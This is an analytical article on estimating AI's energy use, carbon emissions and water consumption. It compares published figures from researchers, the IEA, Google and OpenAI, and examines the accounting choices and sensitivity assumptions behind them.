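Kolasi and Damiani estimate that AI will use almost 1,900 TWh of energy in 2026, about 1.1% of the world's total. They describe their results as a first approximation. They argue that researchers should count AI's supply chain, just as they count the water used to grow cattle feed when assessing a burger.

They start from an estimate by S&P Global that data centres used 788 TWh of electricity in 2025, and assume that AI accounts for 40% of it, or 315 TWh. They then convert this to primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations lose when they turn fuel into electricity. That raises it to 709 TWh. The rest comes from factories, freight, construction, industrial robots and the effects of AI on the wider economy. Removing these one at a time shows how much each contributes:

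| What the total includes | TWh in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everything | about 1,890 |
| Without effects on the wider economy | 1,321 |
| Also without industrial robots | 1,073 |
| Also without materials, chip factories, freight, construction and telecoms | 709 |
| The same, as electricity | 315 |
| The same, with the IEA's 485 TWh for all data centres | 194 |

The last row is an average of 22 gigawatts, within the range from the IEA's figures. Almost all of the tenfold difference comes from what Kolasi and Damiani include.

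Kolasi and Damiani's 40% share is not extreme, since the IEA's figures imply 31% for 2025 and between 34 and 40% for 2026. The bigger problem is the S&P total of 788 TWh, which includes small server rooms and cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin alone uses roughly 140 TWh, so applying the 40% share to the total counts about 56 TWh of mining as AI, although only some miners have switched to AI work. Kolasi and Damiani prefer the S&P figure because they believe the IEA mostly covers hyperscale data centres, the largest type, and colocation sites, which rent out space. But the IEA's model also includes data centres that companies run for themselves.

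Kolasi and Damiani define AI broadly enough to include 5 million industrial robots, and they count all the energy these robots use, at 22,000 kWh a year each. The robots are the hardest item to justify in a comparison with chatbots, because many of them would be welding cars and stacking boxes even without language models.

A life-cycle total should include the supply chain, but some of the amounts are doubtful. The estimate for chip factories starts with the industry's electricity use, calculated from the area of silicon it processes. 40% of that is then assigned to AI, partly because AI chips bring in about half of the industry's revenue. AI chips are expensive, so their share of revenue is probably much larger than their share of silicon. The result is 120 TWh for AI, compared with the 24 TWh of electricity that TSMC used for all its products in 2023, although the 120 TWh also includes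 energy used earlier in the supply chain.

They assign to 2026 60% of the energy used to make all the steel and other metals in the world's data centres, on the grounds that construction has surged. But their capacity figures rise only from 125 to 133 gigawatts, or 6%. Using 6% would cut the energy for steel and other metals from 71 TWh to about 7 TWh, a small change to the total.

### Do cheaper queries raise the total?

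In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and they call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound. A rebound of 50% cancels half of the energy saved, and a rebound above 100% means that total use rises. Kolasi and Damiani consider the evidence for rebounds above 100% overwhelming, and give steel, fertiliser and irrigation as examples.

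Recent figures for AI look like another example. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. Yet the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, and that use at AI-focused sites grew even faster. If the energy per task fell tenfold while the total at AI-focused sites rose by half, those sites could have handled 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The number of users only tripled, so the rest of the growth must come from more tasks per user, heavier tasks, or training.

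That does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. If a query's energy halves, the rebound exceeds 100% only if people send more than twice as many queries because of the change. Many people would have sent more anyway, because the models improved and more companies built products on them. Ostrovsky attributes the rise to larger, more capable models, which use enough extra energy to outweigh the savings and also attract more customers. Nobody has measured how much of the growth would have happened without the efficiency gains.

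Electricity is also a small part of what AI costs, so saving it does little to lower prices. But most improvements that save electricity also save time on expensive chips, and those savings are large enough to make free chatbots and long-running agents affordable to run. The rebound therefore probably comes mainly from lower chip costs.

According to the IEA, efficiency gains offset most of the growth in the use of data centre equipment in the early 2010s. In its most pessimistic scenario for AI adoption, this happens again and data centres' electricity use levels off at around 700 TWh. In its scenario of strong adoption, their electricity use exceeds 1,700 TWh in 2035.

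For now, the supply of chips limits how far the total can rise. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. While companies run every chip they can get, making queries more efficient frees chips for other work, and data centres use about as much electricity as before, a rebound of roughly 100%. The rebound would exceed 100% if cheaper queries made AI profitable enough for companies to build data centres they would not otherwise have built.

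Kolasi and Damiani's own rebound figure, 568 TWh, concerns savings outside data centres. They assume that for every unit of energy AI uses, it saves ten units elsewhere over five years, for example by improving factories or shipping routes, and that people then respond by using 140% of what was saved:

$$\frac{709 \times 10 \times (1.4 - 1)}{5} \approx 568\ \text{TWh a year}$$

The figure of 10 comes from a technology industry body, and the 140% rebound is from the low end of published estimates, which run from 110 to 800%. A rebound of 110% would reduce the extra energy to 142 TWh a year, and at 90% AI would cut the world's energy use by that amount. Whether the largest item in the total after data centres is positive or negative therefore depends on the assumed rebound.

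In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, better chips and software cut data centres' electricity use by more than 15% in 2035, to about 970 TWh, while demand for AI stays the same as in the central projection. Any rebound in demand would reduce that saving, and a rebound of 100% would remove it.

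## How are emissions and water use worked out from the electricity?

Analysts estimate the carbon dioxide emissions and water use of a single query rather than measuring them directly. They multiply the query's electricity use by average rates for the power stations and the data centre. Because these rates vary, two companies whose queries use similar amounts of energy can report emissions that differ fivefold and on-site water use that differs more than a hundredfold.

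### Emissions from one query and from a year

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Analysts give it in grams or kilograms of CO2-equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Jegham and colleagues use 0.3528 kg per kWh for OpenAI's models, a figure from Microsoft's reporting. That equals 0.3528 grams per watt-hour, so a short GPT-4o query causes

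$$0.42\ \text{Wh} \times 0.3528\ \text{g/Wh} \approx 0.15\ \text{g}$$

The same multiplication converts their yearly projection of 391 to 463 GWh into emissions of 138,125 to 163,441 tonnes, which they compare with those of 30,000 petrol cars. The conversion is correct, but any error in the electricity estimate also affects the result. If we count only the months of 2025 when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model, it would have used roughly 162 GWh and caused about 57,000 tonnes of emissions.

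If OpenAI trained and served GPT-4o on grids with this carbon intensity, the final training run caused about 15,000 to 19,000 tonnes of emissions, and the 155 GWh used for all ChatGPT messages between the model's release and its replacement caused about 55,000 tonnes.

For 2026, we can start from the 0.15 grams of emissions that Chun and colleagues give for OpenAI's median query. At 4.3 billion messages a day, that comes to 645 tonnes a day, or about 235,000 tonnes a year. This total is a minimum because it is based on a median.

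### Why Google reports 0.03 grams and OpenAI 0.15

Vahdat and Dean give 0.03 grams for Google's median Gemini prompt. OpenAI's median query uses 1.4 times as much electricity but causes five times the emissions. Dividing each company's emissions by its electricity gives the carbon intensity behind them:

| Estimate | Electricity | Emissions | Implied carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short GPT-4o query, outside estimate | 0.42 Wh | 0.15 g | 353 g/kWh |
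| Google's median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | about 125 g/kWh |
| OpenAI's median query | 0.33 Wh | 0.15 g | about 455 g/kWh |

Google's emissions figure is rounded to one digit, so the true carbon intensity could be about 105 to 145 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google's prompt would cause 0.11 grams of emissions at OpenAI's intensity, and OpenAI's query would cause 0.04 grams at Google's.

Most of the gap probably comes from the accounting method. Location-based emissions are calculated from the mix of power stations on the local grid. Market-based emissions also take account of the clean power a company has contracted to buy, wherever it is generated. Suppose a data centre uses 100 GWh a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and its owner has contracts for 75 GWh of wind power. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes, and its market-based emissions are about 10,000.

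Vahdat and Dean write that Google applied its average "fleetwide grid carbon intensity" for 2024, but they don't name either method. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) gives the US average as 369 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google's figure is about a third of that, even though it also includes emissions from making the hardware. Because Google runs many of its data centres in the United States, a figure this low almost certainly means it counted its clean power contracts.

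Chun and colleagues instead used a location-based method, matching each US request to the regional grid in the hour it ran. Their result is about 23% above the US average.

The case for market-based accounting is that a long-term contract can pay for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. If the developer would have built it anyway, the contract changes who claims the clean power but leaves total emissions the same. Another problem is that a company can buy solar power generated at noon to cover servers that run on gas at night. Market-based figures can also fall without any change to the computers. Vahdat and Dean report that over one year the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold and its emissions fell 44-fold, so emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by about a quarter.

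It is not clear whether data centres use dirtier electricity than average. Guidi and colleagues estimated that 403 very large US data centres, most of which also do ordinary computing, emitted more than 52 million tonnes of CO2 from May 2024 to April 2025, at a carbon intensity 52% above the national average. In November 2026 the journalist Emily Atkin reported a peer-reviewed Harvard estimate of 31 million tonnes a year, apparently from the published version of the same work. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) noted that this is more than Denmark emits. If the electricity estimate stayed the same, the lower total would imply about 335 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is below the national average. Atkin considers even the lower total a massive undercount, because nobody outside the companies knows how many such data centres exist or how much electricity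 they use.

### Average and marginal power stations

A grid's average carbon intensity is its total emissions divided by its total generation. Its marginal intensity is the carbon intensity of the power plants that produce more when demand rises. If a grid gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and wind and 40% from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, its average intensity is 180 grams. If the nuclear and wind plants are already producing all they can, gas plants meet any extra demand, including an extra query, so the marginal intensity is 450 grams.

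The average suits a company dividing the grid's total emissions among its customers, while the marginal figure is better for someone deciding whether to add a load. Chun and colleagues' 455 grams is plausible as a marginal figure, but it could equally be an average for regions that burn a lot of coal and gas.

Comparisons between countries also rely on averages. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), a press release from a Swedish company that sells access to AI models, puts emissions from a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 at 0.4 grams of CO2 in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas, on identical hardware. At the US average intensity, the Texas figure corresponds to almost 9 Wh, so the typical request must use much more electricity than a chat message.

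The ranking is believable, since Sweden generates most of its electricity from hydropower, nuclear and wind. The size of the benefit is less certain. If Sweden would otherwise have exported the electricity to a neighbour that burns gas or coal, using it for AI causes more emissions per kilowatt-hour than the Swedish average.

### Gas turbines and hardware

Some data centres generate their own electricity. Sustainable AI Group's CLEER calculator assumes by default that gas generators at the site supply the power and emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. An efficient modern gas power station emits roughly 400 grams, but generators at a data centre are often smaller and waste more of the fuel's heat. With CLEER's defaults of 640 grams and a PUE of 1.45, Google's median prompt would use 0.32 Wh and emit 0.20 grams, almost seven times the emissions Google reports.

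Estimates commonly leave out fuel burned at the data centre. Jegham and colleagues do so because it is normally limited to backup generators and heating. In 2023, Microsoft's direct emissions, which also include company vehicles and refrigerant leaks, were only 1.6% of those from its purchased electricity. But for a site that runs on its own gas turbines, leaving out this fuel would omit nearly all the emissions.

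They also leave out hardware manufacturing, because spreading it over an unknown number of queries could inflate the result. This worry is reasonable, but the omission is not always small. Indirect emissions from suppliers, construction and other sources made up 66% of Microsoft's total in 2023.

Manufacturing makes up a larger share of emissions when the electricity is cleaner, or when the accounting method counts it as cleaner. For example, if making a server and its share of the building emits 12 tonnes, and the server runs for six years at 10 kilowatts, manufacturing adds 228 grams an hour, or 23 grams per kilowatt-hour. That would add 5% to OpenAI's 455 grams, but it would be about a fifth of Google's total.

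### Two ways to measure water

In *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'*, Li, Yang and colleagues distinguish water withdrawal from water consumption. Withdrawal is all the fresh water that a data centre or power station takes from rivers, lakes or the ground, including through the public supply. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates.

A data centre's cooling tower evaporates some water to carry away heat and recirculates the rest. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator discharges it after three to ten cycles and adds fresh water. About 80% of the water withdrawn evaporates.

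Power stations return most of the water they withdraw. The average US power supply withdraws 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour and consumes 3.1, so it withdraws about 14 times as much as it consumes. Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. Quoting the withdrawal figures, even correctly, can therefore make AI's water use look 11 times larger. The other figures here are for consumption, unless the source is unclear.

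On-site water evaporates in cooling the data centre. Off-site water is what power stations consume in generating its electricity, including evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres consumed per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Analysts use a similar factor for off-site water, in litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and the formula combines the two:

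$$\text{Water} = \frac{E}{\text{PUE}} \times \text{WUE}_{\text{on-site}} + E \times \text{WUE}_{\text{off-site}}$$

$E$ is the query's energy including cooling. Dividing it by PUE gives the computing energy, which the on-site factor applies to. The off-site term uses all of $E$, because power stations also generate the electricity that runs the cooling.

One litre per kilowatt-hour is the same as one millilitre per watt-hour. For GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues assume 0.30 on-site and, in their first version, 3.142 off-site:

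$$\frac{0.42}{1.12} \times 0.30 + 0.42 \times 3.142 = 0.11 + 1.32 = 1.43\ \text{mL}$$

Power stations account for 92% of this, although public discussion is mostly about cooling.

The assumed location can matter as much as the model. For DeepSeek's data centres in China, the first version assumes 1.20 litres of water per kWh on-site and 6.016 off-site, a PUE of 1.27 and a carbon intensity of 0.6 kg per kWh. On these values, a short query to DeepSeek-R1, estimated at 23.8 Wh, causes about 14 grams of emissions and consumes about 166 mL of water. With the values assumed for Microsoft's data centres, the same computation would cause about 7 grams and consume about 72 mL. The Chinese values are national averages, so DeepSeek's own sites could be better or worse.

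### Comparing the companies' water figures

| Figure | Electricity | On-site water | Off-site water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short GPT-4o query, outside estimate | 0.42 Wh | 0.11 mL | 1.32 mL |
| Google's median Gemini prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | Not included |
| Altman's average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 mL, boundary not stated | |
| OpenAI's median query, 2026 | 0.33 Wh | 0.002 mL | 0.91 mL |

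Google's 0.26 mL, about five drops, covers only cooling at the data centre. It leaves out the water consumed in generating the electricity, an omission Mukherjee criticised. At the average US off-site rate, that would add 0.75 mL per prompt, bringing the total to about 1 mL, or 20 drops. Google could argue that its own off-site figure should be lower because wind and solar farms consume hardly any water. Li and colleagues note that a company's clean power purchases can lower its market-based water footprint just as they lower its emissions, but Google's published figure does not include a market-based estimate of off-site water.

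Willison (2025) quotes Altman's figure as 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 mL. That is a little under 1 mL per watt-hour, close to Google's on-site rate and about three times the rate Jegham and colleagues assume for Microsoft. It is much too low to include the water used by power stations on an average American grid, so it is probably an on-site figure, though Altman did not say so.

If so, OpenAI's later figure of 0.002 mL looks like a 160-fold improvement in a year. Some of the change may be real, because new data centres often use cooling systems that evaporate almost no water. But Altman gave an average, while Chun and colleagues gave a median, which can be low even when sites handling almost half the queries use far more water. If 60% of queries went to sites that evaporate 0.002 mL per query and 40% to sites that evaporate 0.3 mL, the median would be 0.002 mL and the average would be 0.12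 mL, 60 times higher.

OpenAI's off-site figure is about 2.8 mL per watt-hour, a little below the usual US averages. OpenAI's total of roughly 0.9 mL is close to what Google's would be if it included water used at power stations, so nearly all of the hundredfold difference between the companies' figures comes from reporting different parts of the total.

None of the four figures includes the water used to make the chips. Li and colleagues think this is likely to be significant but found little data on it. Apple, for comparison, reports that its supply chain accounts for 99% of its water footprint.

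### Trading water for electricity

Each litre of water that evaporates absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, so removing 1 kWh entirely by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres. Google's average of about 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing suggests that evaporation provides much of its cooling. Li and colleagues cite a range from 1 to 9 litres per kilowatt-hour. The upper figure, for a large data centre in Arizona in summer, is more water than the servers' heat alone could evaporate.

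A data centre can avoid evaporation by using dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes. They consume no water on site but use more electricity, especially on hot days, which raises emissions and the amount of water power stations consume. Li and colleagues warn that switching to dry coolers could worsen overall water stress.

Whether it does depends on the grid. The next table gives the litres of water that two hypothetical data centres consume per kilowatt-hour of computing. One evaporates 1.2 litres on site and has a PUE of 1.10, while the other evaporates none and has a PUE of 1.25. The off-site rates are the state and national averages that Li and colleagues use.

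| Grid | Off-site rate | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.29 L/kWh | 2.6 L | 1.6 L |
| US average | 3.14 L/kWh | 4.7 L | 3.9 L |
| Washington state | 9.50 L/kWh | 11.7 L | 11.9 L |

Dry cooling saves water overall in Texas and on the average grid. In Washington, which relies heavily on hydropower, it slightly increases total water use. In every case it uses 14% more electricity, which at the US average carbon intensity adds about 55 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour of computing.

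Using hydropower can also cut emissions while increasing water consumption. By Berget AI's figures, moving a request from Texas to Sweden would cut its emissions by nearly 90%. But Li and colleagues put the water consumed in generating electricity at 6.0 litres per kilowatt-hour in Sweden, almost five times the rate in Texas. It is debatable how much of a reservoir's evaporation to assign to electricity, since many reservoirs also store water for farms and towns.

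Running a data center when solar power is most plentiful can lower its emissions but increase its water use, because cooling towers evaporate the most water on hot afternoons. In a five-day sample of Virginia's grid in April 2022, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the carbon and water intensity of the electricity.

### The water total for GPT-4o

Jegham and colleagues put GPT-4o's water consumption for 2025 at 1,334,991 to 1,579,680 kilolitres. Dividing by their electricity total gives 3.41 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is exactly what the formula gives with the first version's values:

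$$\frac{0.30}{1.12} + 3.142 = 3.41\ \text{L/kWh}$$

The current version of *How Hungry is AI?* lists off-site water use as 4.35 litres instead of 3.142, which raises the sum to 4.62. The yearly total has not been updated to match. With the new value, it should be about 1.81 to 2.14 million kilolitres, 35% higher.

According to Li and colleagues, the lower value comes from a World Resources Institute guide, which they preferred because it covers many countries with a single method. The higher value comes from a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on US data centres. Neither is obviously wrong, and the choice between them changes the total by more than the width of the published range.

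The electricity total causes a larger error in the other direction. For the months when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model, 162 GWh would have consumed about 0.55 million kilolitres of water at the lower value and 0.75 million at the higher one.

The paper compares its total with the annual drinking needs of 1.2 million people, which works out at 3 litres a day each. An American uses roughly 300 litres a day at home, so the same amount would cover the home use of about 12,000 people, although much household water returns to rivers through the sewers.

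### The bottle of water

The best-known claim about AI and water, that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email, grew out of work by Li and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3 consumed 500 mL of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length replies, depending on when and where it ran.

Their starting point was a remark in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper that generating 100 pages of text took about 0.4 kWh, or 4 Wh a page. They assumed a server used 4 Wh per request, with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. For Microsoft's average US data centre, with a PUE of 1.17, this gives

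$$4 \times 0.55 + 4 \times 1.17 \times 3.142 = 2.2 + 14.7 = 16.9\ \text{mL}$$

or about 30 replies per bottle. The result ranges from 10.5 replies in Washington state to 70 in Ireland, mainly because of how the electricity is generated.

Li and colleagues called their estimate conservative, citing tests in which smaller models used 10 Wh or more per request. The companies' later measurements were far lower. At OpenAI's 2026 median, a bottle of water would be enough for about 550 queries.

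The claim that one email consumes a half-litre bottle of water leaves out the 10 to 50 replies that the original estimate covered. OpenAI links the claim to the *Washington Post*, and Chun and colleagues cite a 2024 article there by Verma and Tan. At average US rates of water use per kWh, an email would need about 140 Wh to consume that much water, more than 400 times the energy of OpenAI's median query. The blogger hauntsaninja calculates in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* that the *Post*'s energy figure was 175 times the one in the GPT-3 paper. If a page holds 500 words, the GPT-3 figure is 0.8 Wh for a 100-word email, and 175 times that is also 140 Wh. The claim therefore seems to come more from an energy figure that was far too high than from an error about water.

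Hauntsaninja then divides by another six because OpenAI had cut its prices sixfold, and concludes that the *Post* was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Prices are weak evidence about energy, but the first factor does not depend on them.

The story was still circulating in June 2026, when *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described an "incredible amount of water consumed to cool the servers". Even in Li and colleagues' original estimate, cooling accounted for only 13% of the water.

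A UN report gives another high figure of about 29 mL of water per text prompt, and projects that the world's data centres will use 9.3 trillion litres a year by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*. Dividing that annual total by the IEA's earlier projection of 950 TWh gives 9.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the higher US average. At that rate, 29 mL corresponds to almost exactly 3 Wh, so the prompt figure looks like the outdated 2023 energy estimate multiplied by a very high water rate.

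### Altman's almond

In a September 2026 podcast, Altman said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as producing one almond in California. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water* quotes him as saying he was working from memory and "it might be wrong, but it's close". He said the comparison used "total true water accounting" and went beyond what happens in one data centre.

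At the 0.32 mL per query that Altman had given in 2025, 38,000 queries use 12 litres of water, which is in line with published estimates for a California almond. He was therefore probably using that figure, which is too low to include the water used by power stations. At the 0.91 mL of off-site water per query that his company published three months later, 12 litres would cover about 13,000 queries. An almond still takes thousands of times as much water as a typical query, but Altman overstated the ratio about threefold.

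In the same interview, he compared the on-site water use of a modern, very large data centre with that of an office building, where people use sinks and toilets. A 100-megawatt site running at full power uses 2.4 GWh a day. At the rate implied by OpenAI's median, it would evaporate about 14,500 litres a day, as much as an office with a few hundred workers might use. At Google's average rate, it would evaporate 2.6 million litres a day. Altman's comparison is fair for a site with dry or closed-loop cooling but badly wrong for one with cooling towers.

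Becker asked two researchers about the almond claim, and they said public data could not confirm it. Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors, said a single statistic leaves out variables such as the site's location, the weather, the cooling system and the length of the answer. Michael Kiparsky, who directs a water institute at the University of California, Berkeley, said there was no published data for California and that the public data "seems all over the place".

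### Where the water comes from

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so analysts can add up emissions from around the world. Totals for water hide important differences, because the effect of using a litre depends on where it is taken. A litre evaporated beside a large river in a wet region has little effect because rain replaces it, but using a litre from a shrinking aquifer may leave less for a nearby farm or town.

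The 100-megawatt site with cooling towers would use 2.6 million litres of water a day, as much as nearly 9,000 Americans use at home. That is a heavy load for a small town's water system but a minor one for a large city's. At the US average rate, the power stations supplying the site would consume about 7.5 million litres a day, almost three times as much, but this use would be spread across many places, some of them hundreds of kilometres away. The on-site use is therefore more likely to cause a local shortage.

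Data centres mostly use drinkable water. Li and colleagues, citing Google's environmental report, say that the company evaporated more than 23 billion litres at its own data centres in 2023, and that nearly 80% of the water it withdrew was of drinking quality. They also point out that crops draw largely on moisture in the soil, while data centres depend on rivers, lakes and groundwater. This difference weakens comparisons with farming, though less so for California almonds, which need irrigation through the dry summer.

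Annual averages also hide seasonal variation. A data centre cooled with outside air needs extra water only when the air is too hot or too dry. Its yearly WUE can be low even if it draws heavily on the local supply during a heatwave, when households and farms also need the most water.

A global sum can therefore favour the wrong design. In the Washington state example, dry cooling slightly increases total water consumption by adding a small amount of evaporation from reservoirs elsewhere, but it removes all demand on the local supply. This is worthwhile if the data centre's town is short of water.

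Vahdat and Dean say that Google assesses the health of local watersheds when choosing how to cool a site and limits water use where water stress is high. Google also aims to replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes, averaged across its offices and data centres. Replenishment helps a water-stressed town only if it happens in the same watershed, and an average across all sites does not guarantee that.

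Outsiders would need figures for each site, ideally by month, to judge any of this. Becker reports that California's legislature passed two bills on data centre water in the summer of 2026, and that both were awaiting the governor's signature in early September. One would require operators applying for business permits to report where their water comes from and how much they use.

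## Which assumptions change the result most?

A billion queries a day at 0.3 Wh each use 300 MWh a day, or 109.5 GWh a year. Annual emissions are about 38,600 tonnes at 353 grams per kilowatt-hour, the carbon intensity that Jegham and colleagues use for OpenAI's models. Annual water consumption is about 373 million litres at the 3.41 litres per kilowatt-hour behind their GPT-4o total.

### One input at a time

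Each row of the table changes one input of that baseline and keeps the others fixed. Any change in electricity use changes emissions and water use in the same proportion, so the first nine rows give only electricity use. The last three inputs do not affect electricity use.

| Input | Value for a low result | Baseline | Value for a high result | Yearly result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
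| Queries a day | 0.45 billion | 1 billion | 6 billion | 49–657 GWh | 13 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 10% | 5% | 37–219 GWh | 6 |
| Output length | 270 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,390 tokens | 59–304 GWh | 5.1 |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 100 billion | 200 billion | 55–219 GWh | 4 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8 | 4 | 62–199 GWh | 3.2 |
| Share of long queries | None | None | 10% | 110–255 GWh | 2.3 |
| Share of maximum power drawn | 40% | 70% | 90% | 63–141 GWh | 2.3 |
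| PUE | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 101–135 GWh | 1.3 |
| Idle capacity and networking | None added | None added | 31% added | 110–143 GWh | 1.3 |
| Carbon intensity | 94 g/kWh | 353 g/kWh | 640 g/kWh | 10,300–70,100 tonnes | 6.8 |
| Off-site water | 1.29 L/kWh | 3.14 L/kWh | 9.50 L/kWh | 171–1,070 million litres | 6.3 |
| On-site water (WUE) | 0.006 L/kWh | 0.30 L/kWh | 1.15 L/kWh | 345–457 million litres | 1.3 |

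The number of queries has the widest range, but mostly because ChatGPT grew so much between mid-2024 and mid-2026. For any one date, the uncertainty is a factor of 1.5 or less.

The assumptions that most affect the energy estimate for a query are utilisation, output length and active parameters. Laboratory tests support treating output length as a multiplier. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), raising the input from 16 to 2,048 tokens had a negligible effect on the energy used for a 256-token reply, while energy rose linearly with reply length. Input length can't be ignored for agents and uploaded books, whose inputs are far longer than 2,048 tokens.

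PUE hardly matters here, and neither does idle capacity, at least for a busy service. Oviedo and colleagues get their 31% by combining allowances of 10% for networking, 10% for spare machines and 8% for uneven demand. For uneven demand, they assume that load swings between 50% and 100% over a day, and that a server draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at full load. At the average load of 75%, the server draws 81% of its full-load power, so each query takes 8% more energy than at full load. If the average load were only 25%, each query would take 72% more. The allowance for uneven demand may also count some idle time twice in this baseline, because Epoch AI derived its 10% utilisation partly from prices that already cover quiet hours.

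The 10% share of long queries is a guess with some evidence behind it. Oviedo and colleagues chose it because long queries would then account for roughly half of all tokens, in line with traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Developers probably send more long requests than ordinary chatbot users do.

The row may still understate the effect at a workplace. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated AI use at Australian universities, with a mixture of chat, document work, coding and reasoning. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical per-query figure by the number of messages people type gave a total about 3.4 times too low for present use, and 15 times too low in a 2030 scenario with many more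 agents. However, the researchers chose the mixture of tasks as an illustration and did not measure what staff and students do.

For emissions, the choice of accounting method can matter more than most engineering choices. Elsworth and colleagues put emissions from Google's 2024 electricity at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method, which they used for their published figure. Reported emissions from the same computation are therefore 3.7 times as high under the location-based method.

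### Batch size

In an appendix, Jegham and colleagues test their assumption that eight queries share a server. They recalculate GPT-4o's energy for batches of 4 and 16 and keep everything else the same, including the observed reply times. Going from 4 to 8 cuts the energy per query by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cuts it by another 43%. Their estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short query would become about 0.76 Wh at a batch size of 4 and 0.24 Wh at 16.

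Those savings are close to 50%, the most that doubling the batch size could give. Based on the paper's power fractions, the server draws about 5.0 kilowatts with four queries and 5.8 kilowatts with sixteen, so quadrupling the number of queries raises power by only 17%. If a batch of 32 saved another 43%, the estimate would fall to 0.14 Wh. The paper stops at 16 because it treats batches of 4 to 16 as typical for a service that has to reply quickly.

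The energy savings from batching shrink as batches grow. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark of inference power, found that raising the batch size from 32 to 256 cut the energy per token of a 70-billion-parameter model by only about 25%, even though most chips went from less than half busy to almost fully busy. The batch size at which savings run out depends on the model. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder approached it at about 512, while DeepSeek-R1 had not reached it at the largest batch that fitted in memory. An outside estimate that assumes a batch size of 4 when the true size is 8 is therefore wrong by almost a factor of two, while confusing 128 with 256 would make little difference.

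### Tests without batching

A batch of one is the extreme case. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates from settings unlike a large commercial service overstate energy by a factor of 4 to 20. The range comes from comparing their own simulation of busy servers with figures that leave out batching and efficient serving software:

| Model | Without batching | Simulated busy server | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
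| DeepSeek-R1 (IEA estimate) | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (AI Energy Score measurement) | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (IEA estimate) | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 |

The figures in the second column are adjusted to 8-bit arithmetic, so the Llama measurement is 1.01 Wh instead of the original 1.72 Wh.

The top of the range is the least well supported. For Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.11 Wh on busy chips, which would make the overstatement 11-fold, but its figure of 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B would make it 25-fold. The ML.ENERGY figures are a little low because they cover only the chips. Adding the 31% allowance to the simulated figures would narrow the range to between 3 and 16. An overstatement of about tenfold seems a fair summary, and it is larger than the effect of any single input on per-query energy in the sensitivity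 table.

For the same model, a billion queries a day would use 628 GWh a year at AI Energy Score's original 1.72 Wh per query and 33 GWh at the simulated 0.09 Wh. The higher figure, measured in a laboratory, is more realistic when a model processes one request at a time, as may well happen at a hospital that runs its own model for a few dozen doctors.

### Combining the uncertainties

Epoch AI gives a range of about 0.1 to 4 Wh for a GPT-4o query under other assumptions about parameters, utilisation and reply length. At a billion queries a day, this is 37 to 1,460 GWh a year. The low end is easier to reach than the high end. A 270-token reply from a model with 50 billion active parameters uses only 0.08 Wh, while reaching 4 Wh takes a 2,000-token reply, 175 billion active parameters and 5% utilisation together.

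All inputs being wrong in the same direction is unlikely if the errors are independent. Suppose four inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2, so that each true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. Multiplying the four factors gives 16. But some of the errors will usually be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. For inputs that we multiply together, the logarithms of the errors add up, and the combined factor $F$ follows from the individual factors $f_i$:

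$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + \dots + (\ln f_n)^2}$$

With four factors of 2,

$$\ln F = \sqrt{4 \times (\ln 2)^2} = 2 \ln 2 \qquad\qquad F = 4$$

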